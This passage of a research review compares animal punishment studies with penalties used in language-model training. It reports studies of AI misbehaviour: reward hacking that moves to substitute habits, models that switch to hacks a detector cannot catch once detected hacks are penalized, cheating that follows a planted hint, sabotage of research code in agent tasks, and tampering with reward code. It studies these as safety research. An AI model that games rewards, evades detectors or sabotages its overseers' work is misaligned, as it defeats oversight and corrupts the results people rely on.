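Penalizing habit A more than triples the reinforcement of habit B. The penalty helps plain replies by the same amount, but training still makes them slightly less likely. The effect reverses if the habits usually occur in the same replies, because penalizing A then makes B less common too. Many of the counseling replies combined several habits, so it's unclear which effect was stronger.

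"Okay" is the only counseling habit whose rise the paper describes in both runs, and it fails the test. It spread the same way with five other penalties active as with none, so the reward model was evidently rewarding it all along.

The appendix of hit rates tracks each habit during training only from the time its penalty became active, so it doesn't show whether the other habits had already become unusually common by then. Dunham's records of grid biting had a similar gap.

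The appendix also compares the two models at the end of training. The total is lower under Dynalize, so the 20 habits probably didn't just replace one another. But each habit had received its own penalty by then, so one could have risen as a substitute at step 100, been penalized, and fallen again by step 200. The list would also omit any substitute that the proposer never detected.

The order in which the habits were found also doesn't show when they first appeared. The proposer could add only one penalty every five steps and had instructions to skip habits already on the list, so it would have found the 20 habits one after another even if all of them had been present from the start.

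The retraining test has the same problem, because the paper doesn't report how common the new habits were under the original reward model, and its list comes from a run that also used penalties. The very short replies are the best candidate for a substitute, since training on the original reward model had made replies longer. But the published data can't establish whether suppressing the old habits caused any of the new ones, although they do show that removing known faults from a reward model is not enough to stop reward hacking.

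A better test would measure the same fixed list of habits throughout every run, including runs without penalties. Researchers would add one penalty at a time and repeat each run several times, because habits can also differ between runs by chance.

Neural networks that classify images or text provide more direct evidence of substitution. These networks often rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right label in training but not in later use, such as the background of a photograph. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a 2023 finding, called the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. The test requires this kind of increase, but these networks were not language models learning from penalties.

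### Repeated words and echoed prompts

The replies in the Dynalize runs remained readable, but two experiments with much smaller models produced cruder results. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2 to continue the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier gave higher rewards to less toxic text. A second model learned to find low-reward continuations, and training also lowered their probability directly.

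The trained model rarely swore, but its typical answers were "member member" and "contributor contributor". The researchers attribute the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and to a reward that did nothing to preserve fluent English. The squeezing effect is an unlikely explanation, because that effect favors outputs that were already probable, and these phrases are not normal English.

The repetition went away when Zhao and colleagues added a term that kept the model close to its original behavior. The reward for an answer became

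r′ = r − c × ln(p / p₀),

where p is the answer's current probability and p₀ its probability before training. With c set to 10, an answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses about 69 points. The model then gave answers such as "good man", "world leader" and "college professor". With c at 0.1 or 1, the results were essentially the same as without the term.

The term's drawback is that staying close to the original model preserves some of its tendency to swear. The experiment also doesn't cleanly test substitution, because the classifier's score both discouraged toxic answers and rewarded "member member". The phrase could have spread because it scored well, not because toxic answers became rarer.

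In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe a longer series of failures. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles, and rewarded posts that resembled popular ones. After about 100 steps, all eight posts in each group were identical, consisting of the headline and a link. Since they all earned the same reward, the model had nothing more to learn from them.

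The researchers added a penalty for posts that were too similar to one another. The posts then varied, but the model began repeating phrases within each one, so the researchers penalized that too. With several penalties active, the model started to output its own instructions instead of a post.

Krishnan and Evans concluded that the penalties had outweighed the reward. A good post typically received a reward of 0.1 to 0.8, while the penalties could total 0.85. A post with a reward of 0.4 and penalties of 0.5 would score lower than copied instructions with neither. This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the copied text to have earned any reward.

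The evidence for it is weak, however. Krishnan and Evans report no comparison run without the penalties and no figures for how often the model echoed its instructions. To stop the echoing, they reduced the penalties and also rewrote the instructions, so either change could have been responsible. They also say in one place that penalties totaling 0.85 caused the problem, but elsewhere they give 0.85 as the total after they had reduced the penalties from 2.8.

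It is also doubtful that the repeated phrases are substitutes, because the model already repeated phrases before training. In one example, the untrained model got stuck repeating the hashtag "#SpaceX". In a small test after a later run, 28 percent of the untrained model's responses contained significant repetition, compared with 17 percent of the trained model's.

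## Whether suppression lasts and how far it spreads in language models

When Dynalize removed its penalty on overlong stories, the long stories came back and it had to restore the penalty. Developers often keep training a model after fixing a fault, usually with no penalty for the old behavior, so the fault could return. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such fixes last by training models to misbehave, suppressing the misbehavior with several methods, and then training the models further.

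### Models trained to follow a misleading hint

The main experiment used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The researchers first taught two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to cheat by having them imitate 2,000 worked answers. In 80 percent of these, the prompt began with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Some hints claimed, for example, that an expert had chosen option E, and others were grading code that accepted only E. The worked answers to these prompts contained ordinary reasoning with a few inserted sentences about following the hint, and ended with the wrong option.

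The researchers then tried to suppress the cheating. They compared these methods, among others:

- Imitation training used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.
- Gradient ascent made 500 of the original cheating answers less probable, while the model also trained on correct answers to questions without hints.
- GRPO sampled four answers to each new question and gave 1 point for the right option and −1 for the hinted one.
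- PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), the researchers' own version of GRPO, also made the model practice recovering from a cheat that was already under way.

PEARL addresses a weakness of ordinary safety training, which mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If something gets the model past those tokens, it may continue as badly as before. GRPO doesn't correct this, because a model that has learned to start well rarely samples a response that starts badly. PEARL supplies the bad starts as follows:

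1. Before suppression begins, the cheating model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers save the answers that follow the hint.
2. During training, each question provides three starting points. One is the question alone. The other two add the opening of a saved cheating answer, cut off at a random point within its first 256 tokens.
3. The model writes four continuations from each starting point. A continuation earns 1 for the right option and −1 for the hinted one, and training ignores any other result.
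4. The trainer compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point. It then adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, leaving out the borrowed opening.

GRPO and PEARL can also begin with a warmup, which is one pass of imitation training.

The researchers tested the models on 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. They took the questions a model answered correctly without the hint and defined the cheating rate as the share of those on which it switched to the hinted option when the hint was there. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs for the suppression methods.

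| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: right without hint | Right with hint | Cheating | Qwen3-4B: right without hint | Right with hint | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Trained to cheat | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 | 46.8 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
| Imitation training | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
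| GRPO | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 1.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after warmup | 56.0 | 48.6 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

PEARL left both models more accurate on questions with hints than they had been originally, because the hints had sometimes led even the original models to wrong answers.

### What replaced cheating after gradient ascent

Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest cheating rate in the table, but the model got almost none of the hinted questions right. It could still answer questions without a hint, getting 39.5 percent right.

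He and colleagues note that gradient ascent broke the coherence of the model's responses, but they don't describe the responses further. The model probably gave no recognizable answer to most of the hinted questions. Each question had between four and ten options, so a model choosing at random would pick the right one at least 10 percent of the time, and the hinted one about as often. This model picked each less than 1 percent of the time. If it was still choosing among the options, it would have had to work out the right answer and then reject it, which is unlikely.

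The method helps explain this result. The cheating answers consisted mostly of sound reasoning, with a few sentences about the hint, and gradient ascent made all of it less probable. Because it used a fixed set of answers, it could also keep lowering their probability after the model had stopped producing them. Training on questions without hints protected normal answers to those questions, but nothing protected normal answers to questions with hints.

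The same method had a much weaker effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which remained coherent but went on cheating on 44.7 percent of the questions.

### Why GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B

GRPO alone left Qwen3-4B's cheating rate at 74.8 percent, about where it started. He et al. attribute this to a lack of variety in the samples, since the model learns nothing from a question when all four of its answers follow the hint. After a warmup that gave the model some honest answers to build on, GRPO reduced the cheating rate to 1.3 percent.

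Good samples were scarce but probably did occur. Before suppression, the model answered 9.7 percent of hinted questions correctly, so up to a third of groups of four samples would contain a correct answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, which started at 14 percent, up to 45 percent of groups would contain one, and GRPO alone worked well on that model.

A shortage of good samples also can't explain why Qwen3-4B got worse. A model that learns nothing keeps its old accuracy, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 46.8 to 25.1 percent without hints and from 9.7 to 1.3 percent with them.

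The reward for other wrong answers may have caused some of this damage. In plain GRPO, an answer that was neither right nor the hinted option earned −0.2. Suppose three answers follow the hint and the fourth is wrong in another way. The average reward is −0.8, and after division by the standard deviation, the fourth answer has an advantage of 1.73. A right answer in its place would have had the same advantage. So when a group had no right answer, training could reinforce a random wrong one just as strongly as it would a right one. PEARL ignored such answers, and the researchers say they did this to keep them from gaining probability.

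This would explain the lost accuracy, but it should also have reduced cheating, and it may have done so to some extent. The cheating rate covers only questions the model gets right without a hint, and there were far fewer of those after GRPO. As a share of all test questions, switches from the right option to the hinted one fell from about 34 to 19 percent. The published rates don't show how often the model followed hints on questions it got wrong without one.

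The successful methods don't settle the question. PEARL worked without a warmup, but it differed from GRPO in its starting points and in how it treated other wrong answers. The warmup itself may also have caused much of the drop in cheating, since a full course of imitation training reduced the rate to 3.9 percent without any reinforcement learning.

He and colleagues took the model on which GRPO had failed and trained it to imitate 6,000 solutions to mathematics and programming problems unrelated to the hints. Its cheating rate fell from 74.8 to 5.2 percent, and its accuracy on hinted questions rose from 1.3 to 49.6 percent. The model was evidently able to answer honestly, but it rarely did so during GRPO.

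A lack of good samples is therefore probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. Rerunning plain GRPO while ignoring the other wrong answers would show how much harm the −0.2 reward did.

### Whether the cheating returned

To test for relapse, the researchers trained the suppressed models either on the 6,000 unrelated solutions or on the examples that had originally taught them to cheat. The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate in percent.

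| Suppression method | Before further training | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training | 5.9 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

Unrelated training roughly doubled cheating after all three methods. This training did not teach the model to cheat, so the increase looks like a relapse. But it was small, and every rate stayed well below the original model's 26.1 percent. It also differs from resurgence in animals, because the reward for honest answers had not been withdrawn. On Qwen3-4B, all three methods ended between 4 and 5.2 percent after unrelated training.

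PEARL also held up best on GPT-OSS-20B when He et al. retrained the model on cheating examples. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL matched imitation training after 500 examples but allowed more relapse after 2,000. They suggest imitation training did well on Qwen3-4B because its examples targeted the hints directly.

Retraining on cheating examples can teach the habit afresh, so an increase in cheating doesn't prove that the old habit survived. A second experiment included a control for this. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, after which it gave harmful answers to 29.5 percent of unrelated questions. For instance, it suggested that a bored user take expired medicines. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behavior is called emergent misalignment. There was no hint to target, so the researchers suppressed the behavior with 500 general safety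 questions. They then trained both this model and the original, which had never been misaligned, on the insecure code.

| Model | Harmful answers before insecure code (%) | After 2,000 examples (%) | After 18,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Suppressed by imitation training | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Suppressed by imitation from bad openings | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
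| Suppressed by GRPO after warmup | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Suppressed by PEARL after warmup | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

All four models in which the harmful behavior had been suppressed learned it more slowly than the original model did. Suppression seems to have left them with some resistance to it. If the behavior had only been dormant, they should have learned it faster.

The third row tests whether PEARL works just because the model sees bad openings. The model saw the same openings as in PEARL, but it imitated a fixed correction and a safe answer instead of writing its own recovery. It started almost as low as with PEARL, then relapsed nearly as far as with ordinary imitation training. Training on the model's own scored recoveries therefore seems to have made PEARL's effect last longer.

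PEARL also uses up to three times as many samples as GRPO. To check whether this explained its advantage, the researchers gave GRPO 24 samples per question, the same number as PEARL, and left out the warmup for both. After retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code, harmful answers reached 1.5 percent with GRPO and 0.12 percent with PEARL. PEARL still did better, but GRPO without the warmup was also very durable. The warmup that had rescued GRPO on Qwen3-4B made it worse in this experiment. Before any retraining, GRPO gave harmful answers 3.15 percent of the time with the warmup and 0.25 percent without it.

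GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's rewards and rated the final answers, which could have favored PEARL. But PEARL also had the lowest rates of harmful answers when three other models judged them.

### Later rewards and penalized content

A harder test of durability is to reward a model for the behavior its earlier training discouraged. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) ran this test on models trained to have a particular character and values. Rewarding them for no longer refusing in certain conditions made every model take harmful actions more often in a simulated agent task. But scores on misalignment tests generally got only slightly worse, and extreme emergent misalignment stayed close to zero.

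*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) suggests why safety training can survive later rewards for harm. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can strengthen only what the model already produces, and safety-trained models seldom produce harmful answers. In one of the paper's settings, two models without safety training learned to exploit users harmfully when trained with GRPO, while safety-trained models of the same size did little or none of this. Penalties can likewise fail to remove a bad behavior that a model rarely produces during training.

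Training can also leave penalized content in the model. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) found that a small model could guess certain passwords 13 percent more often than chance, even though it had only been trained to avoid them. This happened only in a specially designed setup.

### Safety training that worked in chat but not in agent tasks

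A behavior may also disappear in one setting while continuing in another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported such a case, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, and it tried to sabotage the research project's code when asked to work on it.

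The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model acts through tools instead of just replying. For example, it attempted the sabotage again. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

More varied safety training reduced the problem, which suggests that the chat prompts had covered too few situations. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did inoculation prompting, which presents cheating as acceptable during training.

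*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar gap in a version of GPT-4.1 that had developed emergent misalignment. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave many when its instructions set up a coding context. The original misalignment may have come from code. Several coding-related openings had the same effect, so the failure did not depend on one exact phrase.

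Safety training doesn't always fail in agent tasks. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Plaut in which safety training persisted in agents through later training to be helpful. But that study tested whether good behavior survives further training, not whether safety training in chat removes misbehavior in other settings.

Suppressing one form of misbehavior can reduce a related one without eliminating it. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a model that had learned milder ways to game its rewards tampered with its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. Removing its flattery of users through further training made the tampering much rarer but did not stop it.

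### An internal direction linked to punished outcomes

A penalty could also change how a model behaves in unrelated tasks, an effect somewhat like conditioned suppression in animals. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) looked for general effects of reward and punishment inside language models.

The behaviors a model is penalized for usually already have associations in the text it learns from. Insecure code, for example, is linked to carelessness or malice. To remove such associations, the researchers built a maze out of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Stepping on a ruler earned a reward, stepping on a card index brought a punishment, and stepping on a receipt brought a very small penalty. At each step, the model read which emoji lay in each direction and answered with a compass letter. Reinforcement learning taught it to find the rulers and avoid the card indexes.

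The researchers then compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They took the average activations for routes that ended in punishment and subtracted the average for other routes. The difference is a direction, a pattern of changes across these numbers. They calculated a direction for rewarded routes in the same way, and the two directions were nearly opposite.

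Next they added the punishment direction to the activations while the model did unrelated tasks, a technique called steering. The model refused more requests and became less confident that its answers were correct. On mathematics problems it got stuck in loops, interrupting sound reasoning to say that it had made a mistake. It also described itself in more negative terms. The direction favored words about failure and impossibility, and it pointed partly towards the model's representations of negative emotions. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects.

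The effects remained when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward, so the emoji themselves did not cause them. The effects also appeared when the researchers steered models that had never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the direction existed before maze training, which merely made use of it. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the direction was more active after wrong answers than right ones, even when the model's confidence was similar. The researchers call the direction a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals.

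These results show one way a penalty in one task could affect others. They don't show that ordinary penalties have this effect, because the refusals and self-doubt came from adding the direction artificially. To test whether they do, researchers would need to compare unsteered models before and after training with penalties. The effects also largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, so they may not be specific to reward and punishment.

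### Whether the direction is a feeling

Han and colleagues do not claim that the model experiences anything. In an online discussion of *How's it going?*, Han doubted that the model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the researchers had not tested this rigorously.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether models have states that function like pleasure and displeasure, whether or not they experience anything. He finds that the maze study has not established this, because tracking success is different from feeling good or bad about it. A calm chess player can know that the game is going badly without being upset, and people often become more anxious as they get closer to a goal. An unexpected pain feels bad even when no goal is involved.

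Displeasure normally also motivates an animal to stop or avoid whatever is causing it. Self-doubt and refusal resemble this only loosely. The link to emotion is also weak. Williams notes that the similarity between the maze direction and the main positive-to-negative direction among a model's emotion concepts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. A model can also represent an emotion without having it, as when it writes about a frightened character. Another model used the same emotion representations for the assistant, the user and fictional characters.

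One of his objections is directly relevant to the comparison with animal punishment. The maze reward came from outside the model and changed its parameters directly, so the model could learn without representing the reward, let alone feeling it. Williams found no evidence that the direction helped the model learn from its punishments.

He concludes only that the evidence so far doesn't establish such states in language models, not that models lack them. He suggests testing, among other things, whether the same direction tracks how well someone else is doing when the model is only watching. If it does, it would look more like a general judgment about success than a feeling of the model's own.

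## Animal predictions compared with the language-model results

The animal experiments suggest five predictions about how a language model's behavior should change when it loses reward, whether or not it feels anything. The table gives the overall result for each prediction and an experiment that would test it better.

| Prediction | Evidence from language models | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable alternative rises | Mostly true of single tokens, doubtful for whole behaviors | Measure the rival behaviors before the penalty begins |
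| Suppression is limited to its setting | Often true | Check whether the behavior rises above its earlier rate in an unpenalized setting |
| The behavior can return | True, but the relapses are small | Penalize the behavior that replaced it |
| Unrelated behavior changes | True, but with no sign that fear is the cause | Compare a model's internal activity before and after ordinary penalties |
| Earlier dispositions shape the substitute | Suggestive | Identify the dispositions in advance |

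### The most probable alternative

Dunham expected an animal to replace a punished act with whichever unpunished act it already did most. Ren and Sutherland proved that single outputs follow this pattern in a simplified model. Real networks can depart from it. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

For whole behaviors, which alternative still earns reward seems to matter more. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments in which hacks also earned reward and the detector could catch only some of them. Without a penalty, the models learned to hack at a high rate, and in some cases all of their hacks were detectable. When the researchers penalized detected hacks, the models ended up using undetectable ones at a high rate.

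This is better evidence of substitution than the Dynalize experiments. Where training without a penalty produced only detectable hacks, undetectable hacks were more common with the penalty than without it, as they should be if they were substitutes. The models behaved rather like the pigeons that pecked the wall when pecking the key brought shocks.

Dunham's 1971 rules don't fully explain the result. They rank alternatives by how often and for how long each one is safe, and an honest answer was at least as safe as an undetectable hack. But the hack could earn the reward without solving the problem, and the rules don't account for how well each alternative is rewarded.

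### Three rules applied to one baseline

The imaginary gerbil and the softmax example both started with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the rules are easy to compare. If the second act disappears, the other two have shares of 0.86 and 0.14 under the constant-share rule, and 0.90 and 0.10 under Dunham's 1971 rule. A softmax penalty never removes an option completely, so the table compares the rules at the point where two penalties, each with β = 1, have reduced the second act's share to 0.02.

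| Rule | Leading act | Suppressed act | Least common act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Only the most probable alternative rises | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Each act keeps its share of the remaining time | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Softmax update | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The softmax update favors the leading act most strongly, and a third penalty would raise it to 0.98. The rules differ most clearly on the least common act, which rises under the constant-share rule, stays level under the 1971 rule and falls by half under softmax. The gerbils punished for eating kept drinking about as much as before, so they showed no sign of the decline that softmax predicts.

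All three rules predict that the leading act will rise, but for different reasons. Under Dunham's two rules, it rises because it is safe or because there is spare time, whereas a softmax penalty favors the most likely options, whether or not they are safe or earn anything. A rise in both a gerbil and a model is therefore not evidence that they share a mechanism.

A developer can distinguish between two of these explanations by blocking an option while the model generates text, without training. The remaining probabilities then grow in proportion, to 0.86 and 0.14, as the constant-share rule predicts. Blocking the option is like taking away the gerbil's paper, and penalizing it is like shocking the gerbil for shredding. For a model with independent logits, the two procedures give different results. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with gerbils.

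### Suppression in other settings

Rats that learn to press a lever in one chamber and are then shocked for pressing it in another start pressing again when they return to the first chamber, an effect psychologists call renewal. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that renewal also occurs in a third chamber, where the rats have never pressed a lever or received a shock.

One of Anthropic's models is a close parallel. It learned to cheat on programming tasks and received its safety training in chat. It then behaved well in chat but still attempted sabotage in agent tasks, which were more like the chamber where an animal learned the behavior than the one where the behavior was suppressed.

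Suppression sometimes spreads further. Khalifa and colleagues' penalties for editing files also reduced a different kind of cheating on HumanEval. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming problems and did so 49.8 percent of the time under the system prompt (standing instructions) used in training. A training method that discouraged cheating without detecting it kept the rate near zero under that prompt and three others. But this method prevented the habit from developing, so the result doesn't show that a penalty would work equally well across settings.

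Punishment contrast is a stronger prediction because it requires the behavior to rise above its earlier rate in the unpunished setting. The model experiments described so far don't test this. Researchers could penalize cheating under one system prompt but not another, then check whether cheating under the unpenalized prompt exceeds its rate in a run with no penalties. The animal results give little reason to expect a rise, since Crosbie and colleagues found contrast in only four of 20 conditions.

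### The return of a suppressed behavior

A punished animal can resume the old act soon after the shocks stop, because it continues to learn. Once a model's training has ended and its parameters are fixed, the old behavior can return only through further training or a prompt that elicits it.

In He and colleagues' experiments, further training on unrelated problems brought back a little cheating. But their results for harmful answers suggest that suppression left some resistance to giving such answers rather than a dormant habit.

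Testing for resurgence requires a different experiment, with three phases like those of the rat experiments. Researchers would reward one way of cheating, then reward only honest answers until the cheating had become rare, and finally penalize the honest answers. The squeezing effect predicts that the cheat will return only if it is still among the model's likelier responses. The matching-law account of resurgence predicts that the cheat will return if it still has some value from having been rewarded. Researchers could try to distinguish between these accounts by varying how rare the cheat becomes in the second phase.

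### Effects on unrelated behavior

Early in training, fear of shock makes a rat do less of everything. Penalties can also harm models broadly. When Peng and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles using mostly penalties, it got worse at other reasoning tasks.

However, the damage to models doesn't seem to follow the same course as fear. Fear fades with training, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline only after hundreds of updates with penalties alone. Changes to shared parameters could explain this decline without anything like fear. Han and colleagues linked an internal direction to punished outcomes, and it produced self-doubt and refusals, but only when they added it artificially.

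### Earlier dispositions

Khalifa and colleagues compared two cheating models, each of which used one method almost exclusively. This fits the idea that earlier training shapes later misbehavior, although the models also differed in size.

Both models were also learning to cheat because it earned reward, so their behavior is more comparable to instinctive drift than to a response to punishment. To test the effect of a penalty, researchers could give two copies of a model different secondary cheats and penalize the same main cheat in both. If dispositions matter, each copy should switch to its own secondary cheat.

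### Two equations for punished choice

Psychologists have two main quantitative models of how punishment affects a choice between two rewarded acts. Both extend the matching law, which also underlies the account of resurgence. B₁ and B₂ are the rates of the two acts, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards per hour from each, and P₁ and P₂ are the punishers from each. The constant c is the number of rewards that one punisher offsets.

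In the direct-suppression model, punishment subtracts from the value of the punished act:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (R₁ − cP₁) / [(R₁ − cP₁) + (R₂ − cP₂)].

In the competitive-suppression model, it adds to the value of the other act:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (R₁ + cP₂) / [(R₁ + cP₂) + (R₂ + cP₁)].

This resembles the older dispute over whether punishment weakens the punished act, as Thorndike first thought, or strengthens the acts that compete with it. Klapes (2020), in *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, traces the model of the first view (the direct model) to de Villiers in 1977 and the model of the second (the competitive model) to Deluty's 1976 experiment with rats.

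Suppose a rich act earns 60 rewards an hour and a lean act earns 20, with c equal to 1. The table gives the rich act's predicted share of responses.

| Punishers per hour (rich act, lean act) | Direct suppression | Competitive suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10, 0 | 71% | 67% |
| 10, 10 | 83% | 70% |
| 15, 15 | 90% | 68% |

When only one act is punished, the direct-suppression and competitive-suppression models both predict a shift away from it, so most experiments can't distinguish between them. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, for example, rats received a shock on every tenth press of one of two levers and later strongly preferred the other lever, which either model could explain. Punishing both acts equally is a better test because direct suppression then predicts a stronger preference for the more rewarded act, while competitive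 suppression predicts a weaker one.

### The evidence for each equation

De Villiers ran this test on six pigeons in 1980, and in most conditions each bird shifted towards the richer key. Farley got the same result that year with three more pigeons. In another experiment, Farley's pigeons pecked less overall when punished, but Klapes notes that the competitive model predicts more pecking.

Critchfield and colleagues (2003) found much the same in students who clicked a mouse to earn money and sometimes lost it. According to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, direct suppression fitted the choices of six of seven people better, as well as 11 of 13 cases in a more thorough test. But Klapes and colleagues reanalyzed the larger set in 2018 and found that direct suppression was not convincingly better than a matching law with no punishment term.

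Preliminary results from Lie and Alsop (2007), in *Reinforcement and Punishment in Behavioral Models of Signal Detection*, also favored the competitive model of suppression. Students judged whether a display contained more blue or yellow objects, and were rewarded for correct answers and punished for errors. Unlike the choice experiments, this task had a right answer on every trial, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

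In *Punishment and dynamic choice*, Fontes and Shahan (2025) divided each session into seven parts with different relative rewards for two responses, and gave no signal when the rewards changed. When both responses were punished equally often, preference for the richer one increased, as direct suppression predicts. But the size of the increase did not depend on the rate of punishment, whereas in the example above the preference grows from 83 to 90 percent as the punishers increase from 10 to 15 an hour. When one response was punished more than the other, the subjects shifted away from it. Fontes and Shahan concluded that both experiments challenged the version of direct suppression they tested.

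Neither equation may be right. In *A contemporary quantitative model for continuous choice under reinforcing and punishing contingencies* (2025), Klapes and colleagues compared several models on the choices of 30 people, and the best was neither additive nor subtractive. In Klapes's dissertation, this kind of model gives rewards and punishers separate effects:

log(B₁/B₂) = a log(R₁/R₂) + d(P/R) log[(R₁/R₂)(P₂/P₁)] + log b.

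P and R are the total punishers and rewards, a and d measure sensitivity to each, and b allows for a constant bias. If both acts are punished equally, the equation predicts that the preference for the richer act will strengthen as punishment becomes more frequent relative to reward. Fontes and Shahan's results are therefore a problem for this model too.

### How a training penalty fits the equations

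A penalty resembles direct suppression in that the developer subtracts it from the penalized answer's reward, but in GRPO it also lowers the group average, which raises the advantages of the other answers. In a group of eight, a one-point penalty lowers the penalized answer's advantage by 0.875 and raises each of the other seven by 0.125, a total of 0.875.

With two kinds of answer, the direct and competitive suppression models become identical for GRPO if we apply their additions and subtractions to the rewards. Direct suppression gives rewards of R₁ − cP₁ and R₂ − cP₂, and competitive suppression gives R₁ + cP₂ and R₂ + cP₁. In both models, the first reward minus the second is R₁ − R₂ − c(P₁ − P₂), and GRPO responds only to this difference. The models make different predictions about animals because the matching law depends on the ratio of the values.

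The experiment that best distinguishes the models of punishment therefore has no counterpart in GRPO. When both acts were punished equally, pigeons and people more strongly preferred the one that earned more reward, but in GRPO an equal penalty on every answer leaves the advantages unchanged. The constant c has no counterpart either, because a penalty point always cancels one reward point. By contrast, Klapes notes that in gambling experiments a loss affects people's choices about twice as much as an equal gain.

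The matching law also allows an animal to keep choosing a less rewarding act some of the time, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on whatever earns the most reward. *hacktrace* (2026) tested penalties based on two detectors of cheating on programming problems. With a small penalty, a successful cheat still earned 0.56 or 0.66 points, depending on the detector, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. Cheating was therefore still the best option on problems where no honest solution could pass the visible tests. With a penalty weight of 2, only about 1 percent of answers to new problems were cheats. The matching law predicts a more gradual decline as the penalty grows, but testing this would require more penalty sizes.

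### Differences that limit the comparison

Shock itself provokes reactions, such as the gerbils' grid biting. A penalty can't provoke reactions this way, because a language model doesn't receive the penalty as an input. The trainer calculates it after the model finishes writing and uses it to change the model's parameters.

An animal can also learn what a shock signals. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe how a shock that regularly comes just before food can become less unpleasant, or even encourage the animal to work for the food. Even a person whose only punishment is losing money notices the loss and can respond to it.

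Animals' needs also limit how much they perform any one act. A thirsty gerbil eventually drinks enough, and a pig that earns too little food gets hungrier. A language model has no similar limit, so the probability of its most likely answer can approach 1.

An animal's acts compete for time, but one reply from a model can contain several habits at once. Baldo and colleagues found more than four penalized habits per reply in the model they trained without penalties. Although the probabilities of whole replies must add up to one, the rates of these habits don't have to, so suppressing one habit doesn't necessarily make another more common.

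A model's options also share parameters, so a penalty can spread to answers that resemble the penalized one. Animals generalize too, and Azevedo suspected this had happened when shocks for nose poking seemed to reduce lever pressing. Razin and colleagues could calculate how similar two responses were from the model's embeddings, but animal researchers can't calculate how similar two acts are to the animal.

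### Whether to use the animal work at all

The strongest argument against using the animal work is that researchers can explain the model results without it. The softmax formula and the rewards for each answer account for much of what happened. Even for gerbils, Dunham's rules could not reliably predict which behavior would replace the punished one, and psychologists still disagree about which equation describes a choice between two acts. Terms such as "relapse" can also mislead, because they imply that the old habit was still there when the model may be learning it again.

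The best argument for the comparison is that the animal research offers useful experimental methods. Someone who relied only on the detector in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* would have missed the undetectable hacks, just as someone who counted only key pecks would have missed the behavior that replaced pecking in the pigeons. The animal researchers developed ways to avoid this mistake, such as timing every act, switching which act brings shocks, and delivering the same shocks regardless of behavior.

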